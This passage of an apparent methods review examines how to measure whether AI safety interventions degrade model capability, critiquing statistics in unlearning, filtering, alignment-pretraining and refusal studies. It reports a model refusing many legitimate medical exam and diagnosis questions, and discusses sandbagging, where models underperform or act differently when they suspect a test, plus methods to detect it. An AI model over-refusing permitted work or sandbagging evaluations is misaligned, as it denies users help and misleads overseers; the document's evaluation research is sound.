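Another experiment removed ordinary school subjects from Zephyr-7B and tested the model on related ones. Unlearning law cut correct jurisprudence answers from 77 to 35 out of 108, far more than chance would explain. Unlearning economics cut correct econometrics answers from 52 to 42 out of 114. Li and colleagues describe both as significant degradations, but by the rule of thumb the second is only 1.9 standard errors. On a subject with this few questions, a drop of almost nine percentage points is barely distinguishable from noise, and a claim that unlearning left the subject intact would be even harder to support.

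Testing all 57 subjects separately and reporting the worst would produce false alarms. Kaplan faced a similar problem when studying models' tendencies. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven dimensions did not change, but two dimensions appeared to shift. Kaplan wrote new questions for those two and reported results from only the new questions. An unlearning team could do the same for subjects close to the removed material, and could write several thousand questions instead of relying on MMLU's 100 to 300 per subject.

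Newer unlearning papers still rely on MMLU. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) uses it to measure the knowledge Zephyr-7B retains, and *ICCU* (2026) pools all 57 subjects to detect collateral damage. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, which is enough to support a margin of one or two points for general knowledge, but the pooled score barely changes when virology accuracy falls.

### Filtering the training data

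Filtering is meant to stop a model from learning hazardous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their blocklist flagged every document with at least two terms related to dangerous biology. The single-stage filter removed all flagged documents, and the multi-stage filter removed only those that a classifier also labeled hazardous. They trained one model for each combination of a filter for the main training phase and a filter for a shorter final phase, and reported "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities".

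| Filter (main phase, final phase) | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% | 56.1% |
| Single, single | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% | 55.5% |
| Single, multi | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| Multi, multi | 43.9% | 78.4% | 51.8% | 55.4% | 57.4% |
| Multi, single | 43.2% | 77.2% | 48.9% | 55.7% | 56.2% |

(PIQA and HellaSwag test common sense, and LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage.)

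These models come from different training runs and have low scores, so it is safer to treat their errors on MMLU as unrelated. On that assumption, the model with the single-stage filter in the main phase and the multi-stage filter in the final phase has an MMLU interval from −1.3 to +1.1 points, which supports a claim of no loss with a two-point margin. On HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 items, all four filtered models meet that margin.

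The model with the single-stage filter in both phases did worse, with an MMLU change of −1.7 points (interval −2.9 to −0.5). Some loss is expected because MMLU includes biology, so O'Brien and colleagues also score the 53 subjects left after removing the four most relevant ones. Those four have about 720 questions, and the model answered about 240 fewer questions correctly across all of MMLU. Its accuracy fell by 7.6 points on the hazardous multiple-choice questions that the filter targeted. If accuracy on the four biology subjects fell by as much, they would account for only about 55 of the 240. Unless the filter reduced accuracy on ordinary biology far more than on the hazardous questions, the model was probably slightly worse at other subjects too.

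It is less certain that the filter caused that, because training noise may be large. Two of the models had the same filter in the main phase and differed only in the final phase, yet they scored 47.3% and 54.1% on LAMBADA. With about 5,000 items, that gap is close to seven standard errors. Keeping more biology papers seems unlikely to make a model so much better at completing passages. Variation between training runs is a plausible explanation, but testing it would require a second copy of each model. LAMBADA also accounts for almost all of the 1.8-point rise in the better model's average, so that rise is poor evidence of a side benefit.

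O'Brien and colleagues checked for damage to harmless biology knowledge using MMLU's high school and college biology questions. Biology was the right subject to test, but there are only 454 of these questions, so the smallest workable margin for two separately trained models with accuracies around 50% is about 9 points.

### Adding examples of good behavior

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added text instead of removing it. They generated millions of documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and act well, and mixed them into the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. In one test, the model chose a misaligned action in 9% of scenarios, down from 45%.

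Of the three versions, one received the documents throughout training, one only in the middle phase (the last tenth of training), and one in a short extra phase at the end. The team then gave the models ordinary chat training and tested them on seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | No added documents | Throughout | Middle phase | Extra phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53% | 51% | 47% | 47% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 85% | 74% | 83% | 83% |
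| GSM8K | 35% | 30% | 37% | 36% |
| PIQA | 66% | 55% | 58% | 63% |
| IFEval | 62% | 62% | 62% | 61% |
| PopQA (facts) | 11% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| CUTE (spelling) | 33% | 31% | 32% | 32% |

Tice and colleagues conclude that the safety tax is minimal, reporting that the average score falls by at most four points. But based on the rounded scores in the table, it falls by about 4.6 points for the first version and 2 for each of the other two.

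Some individual losses are much larger. PIQA offers two options per question, so guessing scores 50%. The version trained on the documents throughout fell from 16 points above guessing to 5, a drop of about seven standard errors even if the two models' errors are unrelated. It also lost 11 points on ARC Easy, which amounts to even more standard errors.

The paper describes MMLU and IFEval scores as "largely consistent", but for MMLU this is wrong for two of the three versions. A fall from 53% to 47% is more than 800 questions, and it exceeds eight standard errors even if rounding exaggerates it by a full point. IFEval scores did stay level, but the benchmark has only 541 items, so its interval extends to a loss of at least four points.

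Each of these models took about 20,000 hours of processor time to pretrain, and the team could not afford to repeat the runs with several seeds. The two versions that fell to 47% on MMLU are some evidence that the drop is not a fluke of one run, although both started from the same pretrained model as the baseline. The extra-phase version received a billion additional tokens, half of them new documents, while the baseline received none. Training the baseline on a billion tokens of ordinary text would help more, because it would show whether the content or the additional training lowered the score.

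Tice and colleagues also say that the losses are far from catastrophic, and their data support this. A developer might reasonably accept a six-point loss on MMLU for a large improvement in behavior, but doing so means choosing a wide margin, which is different from finding no meaningful loss.

### A safety patch that needs no training

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, extract a steering direction for safe behavior once from a safety-trained model. They then build it, as a small removable patch, into the weights of other developers' modified versions of that model, which are often less safe than the original. Across eight versions of Llama-3.2-1B, the patch raised the average safety score by about 8.5 points, and the paper reports little change in general ability.

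Han and Takahashi measured general ability with MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They limited each to 1,000 questions and held out about 40% for the final test, which therefore has roughly 800 questions in total. For one patched model with accuracy around 40%, the rule of thumb gives an interval of about ±3.4 points on the two combined, or ±4.8 on MMLU alone.

The average over eight models is more precise, but by an uncertain amount. The interval would shrink to about ±1.2 points if the patch affected different questions in each model, but averaging would not help if it affected the same questions in all of them, because every model answers the same 800. An average can also hide damage to one model, so a company that ships a single patched model needs that model's own result.

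The study does have a useful positive control. Before any patching, the eight modified versions scored on average 9.5 points below the original safety-trained model on the same test of general ability, with individual losses from 1.9 to 13.5 points. So the test can detect serious damage, and the patch apparently did not cause damage on that scale to the group as a whole. Han and Takahashi also report that in a second family of models, Qwen3-1.7B, gains in safety came with a clearer drop in general ability or a clearer rise in needless refusals.

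The patch involves no training, so it has no training noise in the usual sense. But the direction is extracted from 60% of the prompts, and a different split could give a slightly different patch.

### Preference training, and a claim of "within 1%"

In a 2022 paper on helpful and harmless assistants, Anthropic found that preference training with reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered the scores of small models. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on standard language tests when the prompt contained no worked examples, and did about as well as before when it contained some. The company called such gains "alignment bonuses". Because the gains appeared only without worked examples, they may have come from better interpretation of the questions.

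OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared average scores on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams before and after preference training. The average was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. If all the questions were pooled, OpenAI would need about 4,400 of them to rule out a one-point loss. Averaging scores across exams of different lengths would require more questions.

A more recent method comes with a mathematical argument for why general ability should survive. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, feed general questions through the model and collect the resulting internal activity in a matrix K. A layer with weights W turns K into WK. If safety training changes the weights by an amount D with DK = 0, then

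(W + D)K = WK + DK = WK

so the layer's response to those questions stays the same. The method, NSPO, removes the part of each training step that would violate this condition.

The guarantee covers 1,000 sampled questions about common sense, mathematics and code, so other abilities still need testing. Even for those questions it is only approximate, because the team also permits changes along directions that the model uses slightly when answering them.

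Niu and colleagues aim to keep performance from falling more than a small tolerance below the original level. This tolerance is effectively a non-inferiority margin. In their discussion, they describe most losses as "within 1%", with exceptions of up to 2.67%, but their table shows a larger drop of 2.92 points on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test.

The next table applies the rule of thumb to six of the team's seven general benchmarks, with 1% taken to mean a margin of one percentage point. This assumes that the team used the standard test sets.

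| Benchmark | Items | Llama3-8B change (95% interval) | Qwen2.5-7B change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA | 26,529 | −0.71 (−1.2 to −0.2) | −0.04 (−0.6 to +0.5) |
| MMLU | 14,042 | −0.15 (−0.9 to +0.6) | +0.03 (−0.7 to +0.8) |
| MATH | 5,000 | −0.45 (−1.7 to +0.8) | +0.25 (−0.95 to +1.5) |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | +0.98 (−1.3 to +3.3) | +0.31 (−1.8 to +2.4) |
| LiveCodeBench | up to 1,055 | +0.06 (−2.0 to +2.1) | −0.02 (−2.6 to +2.6) |
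| AlpacaEval | 805 | −2.92 (−4.5 to −1.4) | −0.02 (−1.6 to +1.6) |

Four of the 12 results pass: MMLU for both models, and SuperGPQA and MATH for Qwen. Qwen's change on AlpacaEval is near zero and smaller than its change on MMLU, but it doesn't pass because 805 items are too few to rule out a loss of more than a point. If NSPO flips fewer answers than the rule predicts, a few more results might pass.

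Llama's loss on AlpacaEval is real and exceeds the margin. A loss on this benchmark is surprising because the common-sense questions that NSPO used to protect the model came from the same project as AlpacaEval.

The paper's error bars are hard to use because they include data noise on GSM8K but not on MATH. The paper describes them as standard deviations over three runs. But the value for the unmodified Qwen on GSM8K is 1.07 points, exactly what √(p(1 − p)/n) gives for a score of 81.65% on 1,319 items, and most other GSM8K values also match the formula. The MATH error bars are as small as 0.03 points, far below the 0.6 that the formula gives, so they probably do describe repeated runs. The unmodified models have error bars too, which suggests that the three runs repeated the test and not the training.

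The evidence that NSPO does better than older methods is much clearer than the evidence that it stays within 1%. SafeRLHF, one of the methods compared, lowered the same Llama model's scores by 24 points on GSM8K and 44 on AlpacaEval.

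## When the score changes but the ability may not have

A score can drop by far more than noise would explain without any loss of ability. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) compares Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, with the older Claude Opus 4.8 on the 1,273 questions of MedQA, a test in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Fable 5 scored 79.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 95.0%, a gap of about 12 standard errors even in an unpaired test. But Fable 5 refused 222 of the questions and got 96.6% of the others right.

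A significance test can't separate refusal from ignorance if the scorer records both as wrong answers. Shorter reasoning, a misread answer format, or the model's suspicion that it is being tested can also lower a score in a way that looks like lost ability. Telling these causes apart requires item-level data and sometimes a further experiment.

### Five refusals out of 100

A hypothetical model gets 80 of 100 questions right. After safety training it gives exactly the same answers, except that it refuses five questions it used to get right. Its score falls to 75%, which looks like a loss of ability. With five losses and no gains, McNemar's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.06. On a benchmark ten times as long, with 50 refusals, the p-value would be below one in a trillion. The longer benchmark gives stronger evidence that the score fell, but it doesn't show whether the model lost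 ability or refused questions it could still answer.

Refusals change item-level results almost entirely from correct to incorrect. These changes are often concentrated in a few topics and only loosely related to difficulty. Fable 5's MedQA results fit this pattern. Of its 258 misses, 215 were questions that all three comparison models got right. Basic-science questions made up 92% of its refusals but only 45% of the questions it answered.

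Excluding refusals from the score can make a model's ability look higher or lower than it is, because the model's refusals then determine which items are scored. In the table below, a hypothetical model's knowledge stays the same and only the set of refused items differs.

| The five refused items | Score, refusals wrong | Accuracy on answered items | Original model on the same 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
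| All five right before | 75% | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| Four right, one wrong | 76% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| All five wrong before | 80% | 84.2% | 84.2% |

Scoring the original model on the same 95 items removes the false gain or loss, but it doesn't show whether the safety-trained model still has the knowledge needed for the other five. Every number in the table would be the same if safety training had erased that knowledge.

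A tester can put limits on Fable 5's MedQA accuracy, which is 79.7% if every refusal counts as wrong and 97.2% if every refusal counts as right. To match Opus 4.8, Fable 5 would need to answer 194 of the 222 refused questions correctly, or 87%. That seems plausible, since each of the three comparison models got at least 179 of them right. On PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts, answering 102 of the 200 refused questions correctly would be enough. So there is little evidence that Fable 5 has less medical knowledge than Opus 4.8. Okonkwo and colleagues make the stronger claim that, excluding refusals, its accuracy meets or exceeds every other model's. That is harder to support, because they compare Fable 5 on only the questions it answered with other models on nearly the whole test.

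There is also a case for counting refusals as wrong. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts them as wrong so that models can't raise their apparent accuracy by skipping difficult items. This makes sense for measuring how useful a model is, but not for finding out whether an intervention damaged its knowledge. Reporting right, wrong and refused answers separately lets readers assess both.

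### Refusals on culturally sensitive questions

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, asked 26 models survey questions about values and compared the answers with those of people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. A model scores 1 if its answer equals the country's average and 0 if it is as far away as the scale allows. Of the 864 questions, 29 covered topics that safety training often targets, such as gender equality and religious tolerance. On those 29, the open model OLMo-32B changed as follows over three successive stages of training:

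| Stage | Refused | Score on answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| Preference training | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals almost quadrupled, while the score on answered questions rose and then stayed level. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the training filters the model's output without damaging what the model represents.

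The second column alone can't establish that. The figures would be the same if the final model gave the same answers as the first one but refused more questions, and those newly refused questions had averaged 0.43 at the first stage. In that case, the model would have learned nothing and only stopped answering the questions it did worst on. It could also have lost knowledge about the questions it now refuses, and its score on the others would not show the loss.

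To check whether the models still knew the answers to questions they refused, the researchers measured the probability each model gave to every possible answer at the moment of refusal. Across models, the answers inferred from these probabilities scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.690 for answers the models gave freely. This suggests that the models still had much of the knowledge, although the two groups contain different questions and the gap in average scores did not hold up on a broader set of 222 sensitive questions.

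A more direct experiment suppressed the internal activity associated with refusal. The model then gave the answer that its probabilities had favoured.

The classifier that labelled refusals sometimes counted a long, hedged answer as a refusal. The later training stages also teach much besides safety, so the rise in refusals may not come from safety training alone. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats the idea that safety training changes outputs but leaves representations mostly intact as a hypothesis about particular models and interventions, which seems right for this result too.

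### Shorter reasoning

Safety training can also teach a reasoning model to write less before it answers. This may help explain why Huang and colleagues' models lost so much more from the one-line DirectRefusal examples than from SafeChain. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that safety examples with short reasoning made models about as safe as examples with long reasoning did. Examples with no reasoning either failed to improve safety or made the model's reasoning worse.

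*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) tested two small reasoning models on mathematics and found that, for a given question, accuracy tended to rise with response length up to a point and then fall. Across different questions, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer responses were more often wrong, probably because hard problems take more writing. A tester who looks only at the pattern across questions might conclude that cutting the reasoning short is harmless.

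Comparing the length of the response to each item before and after the intervention is a better way to check whether shorter reasoning caused the loss. If it did, the items the model newly gets wrong should mostly be ones on which the original model wrote a lot and the modified model writes much less. The modified model's answers to them will be readable but wrong. Reasoning that runs into the length limit instead produces a long response with no final answer. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) reports how often each model it tests fails to finish its reasoning, and safety papers could easily do the same.

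Whether this counts as lost ability depends on the claim being made. The user gets a wrong answer either way, but if the model solves the problems again when prompted to work through every step, it still has the skill and just no longer uses it by default.

### Answers that the scorer misreads

Most benchmarks use a program to pick the final answer out of the model's text. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found that the choice of program could affect the score more than the choice of model. The same saved answers from one model scored 0.3% when the text had to match the answer key exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match.

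On another benchmark, the model Gemma-4 produced two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct. The official scoring rule ignores unreadable answers, so the model scored 100%. Counting unreadable answers as wrong gives 0.2%. With standardised prompts and scoring, the model got 70.9%.

In item-level data, this kind of failure shows up as empty or unreadable answers, or as answers that are correct in the raw text but marked wrong by the scorer. The losses correlate more with the style of the response than with the subject or difficulty of the question. Unreadable answers are easy to count, but answers that the scorer extracts and fails to match with the key look like ordinary errors. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) separates the two problems and reports that pattern-matching scorers understated the accuracy of a broad set of models, including some that followed the format instructions well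 but lost marks for wordiness. A safety-trained model that adds a caveat to each answer could lose marks in the same way.

Scores affected by scoring errors can look normal. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) describes a bug in an answer extractor that created a false 48-point gap and was found only by reading the raw responses. Refusal counts can be wrong in the same way. If the study had detected refusals by keywords instead of using an LLM judge, four of its five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or overstated.

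### Multiple choice against open answers

Gringras also measured how much the answer format affects scores. Five models answered 220 items twice, once in multiple-choice format and once in open-ended format. The scores below are percentages of safe or correct answers, and the differences are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Items | Multiple choice | Open answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
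| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user) | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |

This is the source of the claim that format moves safety scores by 5 to 20 points. The evidence is solid for the upper end of that range but weaker for the lower end. The interval for the ten factual questions runs from −16 to +15 points. If the 30 TruthfulQA items vary about as much, their interval would be about 9 points either way, so the TruthfulQA difference could be data noise.

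The BBQ result also depends on the version of the study. An earlier post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reported the same open-answer score but a multiple-choice score of 83.0%, a gap of 16.2 points.

Gringras acknowledges that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of format from the effect of scoring, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and an LLM judge marked the open-ended ones. Part of the MMLU gap came from questions that make little sense without their answer options.

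Testing a model in the same format before and after an intervention cancels out any effect the format has equally on both versions. But the effect of format can differ greatly between models. On sycophancy, open answers raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 32.9 points and GPT-5.2's by only 2.9, which reversed their ranking. If safety training changes how a model responds to the format, the measured side effect will depend on which format the tester picked.

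### Differential item functioning

Item response theory offers two ways to look for unusual patterns. One is to test for differential item functioning (DIF), which after a safety intervention means items that became harder than the modified model's overall ability predicts. In the Rasch model, DIF is an extra difficulty d that applies only to the modified model:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b − d))

Suppose ten of the 100 items in the invented example are about chemistry, the original model got eight of them right, and the modified model's five refusals are all on those eight. The modified model now gets three of the ten chemistry items right but still gets 72 of the other 90, or 80%. If the chemistry items were as hard for it as the rest, a model that gets 80% right would get three or fewer of the ten less than once in a thousand tests. The extra difficulty of the chemistry items for the modified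 model is ln(8/2) − ln(3/7), or 2.2 logits.

The differential item functioning (DIF) test finds a clear change in chemistry, although the change in total score was not significant. It doesn't show whether the model is refusing chemistry questions or has forgotten its chemistry, because both would produce the same numbers. It also misses refusals spread evenly across all subjects, because no group of items stands out. The tester should choose the groups in advance.

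### Person-fit statistics

Person-fit statistics need no groups. They measure how likely the whole pattern of answers is, given the model's estimated ability. The usual one, written l_z, starts from the log-likelihood of the answers, with y = 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

l = Σ [y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)]

l_z = (l − expected l) / (standard deviation of l)

A strongly negative l_z means a pattern that would be unlikely at any ability, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones.

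Suppose the invented test has 40 easy items and 60 harder ones, and the original model gets 38 of the easy items and 42 of the harder ones right. If safety training makes it refuse five easy items it used to pass, its score falls from 80% to 75% and l_z is about −2.0, which is unusual enough to investigate. If it instead refuses five harder items it used to pass, the score is also 75%, but l_z is about +0.3 and the pattern of answers looks like that of an ordinary, slightly weaker model.

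### Behaving differently when a test is suspected

A model that suspects it is being tested may act more cautiously than usual or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. This distorts a before-and-after comparison only if the intervention changes how often the model suspects a test or how it responds when it does.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether person fit can detect such behavior. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then gave them 196 items from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. At a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary models, person fit flagged 90% of runs when the caution applied to only one category of harm, 97% when it applied only after a trigger phrase, and 35% when it applied to every item. The researchers explain that a model that changes uniformly looks like a normal model with a different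 ability.

Comparing each model with its own earlier ability estimate caught 84% of the uniform cases. This is useful for checking a model that nobody has retrained. The comparison is much less informative after a safety intervention, because a real loss of ability would cause the same shift. The models tested were also following an instruction, and a model trained to evade detection would probably be harder to catch.

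A better test for suspicion is to write two versions of each item, one that looks like an exam question and one that looks like an ordinary request. If the loss appears only on the exam versions, suspicion is a likely cause. The original model has to answer both versions too, since rewording can make an item easier or harder.

### Checks that separate the explanations

The easiest check is to count refusals, unreadable answers and wrong answers separately. This shows how much of a drop in score could come from refusals, but not whether the model could have answered the refused items. Someone also has to read a sample of the responses, because automatic refusal counts contain errors.

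Rescoring the saved responses with a second answer extractor isolates the effect of the scorer. Berriche and colleagues distinguish this from generating new responses, which mixes the scorer's effect with changes in the model's output. If the two extractors disagree about the size of the loss, a person must read the disputed responses to decide which is right. Even if they agree, both could be wrong, and no extractor can recover an answer the model never wrote.

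Prompting a model for an answer tests whether its refusal hides knowledge, and offering answer options sometimes elicits one. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used WMDP questions about hazardous knowledge and found many that models answered correctly as multiple choice but refused without the options. The method is not reliable, since Fable 5 refused many multiple-choice questions.

Rewording the prompt reduced Fable 5's refusals only a little. It had refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases on RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases. When Okonkwo and colleagues removed the clinical role from the prompt, it still refused 1,011 of those 1,115. Its first diagnosis was right in 39% of the 104 cases it now answered, while the other models managed 21% to 28% on the whole benchmark. Okonkwo and colleagues warn against reading this as a lead, because Fable 5's refusals again determined which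 cases were scored. On multiple-choice items, some right answers will also be guesses. The original model should therefore answer the same items with the same prompt.

The last check is to retrain the modified model lightly and see whether the ability returns. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on facts about new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. But when they retrained it briefly on half of the old questions, it got nearly all of the other half right. The same retraining restored accuracy to 96% even when done at the end of the new training. The model could not have guessed or relearned facts about people who were missing from the retraining data,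 so it must have kept them. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) likewise argues that you can't tell from accuracy at one point in training whether knowledge is gone or only hidden.

For skills such as mathematics, the result is harder to interpret because practice on half of a benchmark may teach methods that help with the other half. Giving the original model the same retraining helps to check for this. If the original improves as much as the modified model, the retraining is teaching new skills rather than uncovering old ones. If the modified model doesn't regain the ability, the ability may be gone, or the retraining may have been too brief. Retraining can also undo the safety intervention along with its side effects, so a recovered score shows that the model retained the ability but doesn't show how well the safer version would perform for users.

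## What released models show about change between versions

The experiments so far compared a model before and after a known intervention, but a new release changes many things at once. Qwen 3, for example, differs from Qwen 2.5 in size as well as training, so nobody can attribute a difference in their scores to safety training. Released models still show how much results on individual items can change while the overall score barely moves. And because there are hundreds of them, researchers can use them to work out which abilities a benchmark measures.

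### A small gain made of large gains and losses

Cacioli gave 2,000 MMLU-Pro items to Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (8 billion parameters), with ten answers per item. The items covered physics, law, psychology and economics. Accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7%. Cacioli then applied the Reliable Change Index, which divides a change by its standard error, to each item separately:

| Change from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | Items |
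|---|---|
| Improved | 306 |
| Worsened | 254 |
| Some variation, but no reliable change | 92 |
| Always right or always wrong in both versions | 1,348 |

The gain of 2.8 points is therefore the difference between much larger gains and losses. Across the 652 items that varied, the share of right answers rose or fell by 67 points on average. Averaged over all 2,000 items, gains on some items added about 12 points to Qwen 3's score, and losses on others subtracted about 9.5.

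The method is too lenient for some items. Cacioli uses one standard error for every item, which sets the threshold for Qwen at 0.107. With ten answers per item, a difference of two right answers counts as a reliable change. That is reasonable for an item the model almost always gets right. But for an item with a steady 50% chance of success, the number of right answers would differ by two or more about half the time, even if nothing had changed.

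Few items were that uncertain, though. The standard error of measurement for Qwen 2.5 was 0.045, which implies an average p(1 − p) of 10 × 0.045² = 0.02 per item. About 160 items with a 50% chance of success would produce that much noise if the model's answers to the rest never varied. Testing Qwen 2.5 twice would then flag about 80 items as changed, or slightly over 100 if the noise came from more items with lower chances of success. Cacioli found 560 changed items, about 470 of which changed by at least four answers in ten. Noise would produce changes that large on at most about 20 items. So most of the changes in Qwen's answers are real.

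Cacioli's permutation test doesn't address this question. It appears to shuffle the version labels, which turns some improvements into losses and vice versa but leaves the number of changed items at 560. In 95% of shuffles, at most 299 items improved, almost exactly the limit expected for heads in 560 tosses of a fair coin. The test therefore shows only that significantly more items improved than worsened (52/√560 = 2.2 standard errors). Cacioli notes that shuffling could produce the 254 losses, but that doesn't make them noise, because fewer than half of the changed items must worsen when more than half improve.

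The evidence that Qwen 3 got worse at law is also weak. In law, 0.8 items improved for every item that worsened. This imbalance would be statistically significant only if more than about 310 of the 560 changed items were in law, which is unlikely because law is only one of four subjects with 500 items each.

Cacioli also compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, but the paper gives the number of changed items as 426 in one place and 591 in another.

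### Changed answers are not always lost knowledge

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) found similar turnover with a simpler method. They tested five updates of open models on 3,000 MMLU-Pro items, taking one answer per item at temperature zero.

| Update | Change in score | Right before | Of those, wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
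| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 (29%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 951 | 277 (29%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 826 | 234 (28%) |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 999 | 274 (27%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 880 | 217 (25%) |

For the Qwen pair that Cacioli tested, the gain is again about 2.2 standard errors. Llama's score fell by 0.6 points here but rose by 1.6 in Cacioli's study. The fall is less than one standard error, so it gives little reason to think Llama 3.1 is worse.

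The share of lost items is similar across the five updates, whether the score fell slightly or rose by 14 points. Guessing may explain many of these losses. MMLU-Pro items have up to ten options, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. If Qwen 2.5 guessed at random on every item it couldn't solve, it solved about 1,050 items and got another 195 right by chance. A new version that guessed at random again on those 195 would miss about 175 of them, almost half of the 365 losses.

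Two other results from Sheng and Lu support this explanation. When they compared a lost item with a kept one, Qwen 2.5 had been less confident about the lost item 81% of the time. On GSM8K and MATH, where the models write out their reasoning and lucky guesses are rare, Qwen 3 lost only 2.6% and 5.2% of the items that Qwen 2.5 had solved.

Cacioli asked each question ten times, but this doesn't rule out guessing. A model can pick the same option every time without good grounds, and an update can make it pick a different one. The update then causes a real, reliable change in the model's answers without changing its knowledge.

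All of these models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and came out between 2023 and 2025, so turnover may differ in current frontier models. The updates were also much larger than most safety interventions. They show that many answers can change while a score stays stable, but not how many answers safety training changes.

### Three abilities behind eight safety benchmarks

Comparing many released models can show whether different benchmarks measure the same thing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this for eight safety benchmarks they had given to 192 models. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying abilities that could explain the correlations between benchmarks. This analysis used the 134 models with complete results.

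Three factors explained 77% of the variation between models:

- **Refusal strictness.** HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB reward models for refusing harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard sits at the opposite end of the same factor because it rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful.
- **Truthfulness.** This factor covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, and is almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
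- **Contextual harm.** AdvBench and Health-ORSC define this factor, which has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

A single factor explained only 47% of the variation, and two explained 69%. The evidence for a third is weaker, since a two-factor model scores better on one of the statistical criteria. The paper's firm conclusion is that there are at least two factors.

An average over these benchmarks is hard to interpret. Models' estimated abilities on OR-Bench-Hard correlate at about −0.7 with those on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. If safety training makes a model refuse more requests, harmful or not, its scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rise and its score on OR-Bench-Hard falls. The average then depends mainly on how many benchmarks of each kind the tester included.

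The team also built a 25-item test for each of the three factors. On models left out of the calibration, the typical errors were 0.047 for refusal strictness, 0.041 for truthfulness and 0.065 for contextual harm, compared with 0.062, 0.048 and 0.067 for random sets of 25 items. Choosing the items carefully therefore reduced the error for refusal strictness but made almost no difference for contextual harm.

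A summary post by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describes these errors as about 5% of a standard deviation. That can't be right for refusal strictness, where the short test's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking, which implies errors of about a third of a standard deviation. The errors are probably on the 0-to-1 scale of the benchmark scores, so 0.047 means about 4.7 percentage points. If the errors before and after an intervention were unrelated, the refusal score would have to change by about 13 points to be significant, so the short tests are too coarse to detect most side effects.

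### Detecting altered models

The same study tested whether a change in a model could be detected by person fit, which flags improbable patterns of answers, or by comparison with an earlier ability estimate. Neither check is enough alone. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore flagged a model if it failed either one, and detected 94% to 97% of altered runs, whether the model was cautious on every item, in one category or only after a trigger phrase. These rates are based on only about 30 runs of each kind. Flagging a model for failing either check will also produce more false alarms than the 10% allowed for person fit alone.

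A third check compares a model's answers item by item with answers collected earlier. The team collected new answers to 500 items from 16 model services, which turned out to offer 14 distinct models, and identified 13 of the 14 this way. The method works because models with similar scores still answer many items differently. A 40-item ability test could not separate 41 pairs of models on any of the eight benchmarks, yet the two models in each pair disagreed on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total.

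When retested after two months, one service gave different results on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items. Chance alone was expected to change 2.0%, so the provider had probably changed something without renaming the model. A developer who tests the original model in one month and the safety-trained version in another could mistake such a change for a side effect of the safety training.

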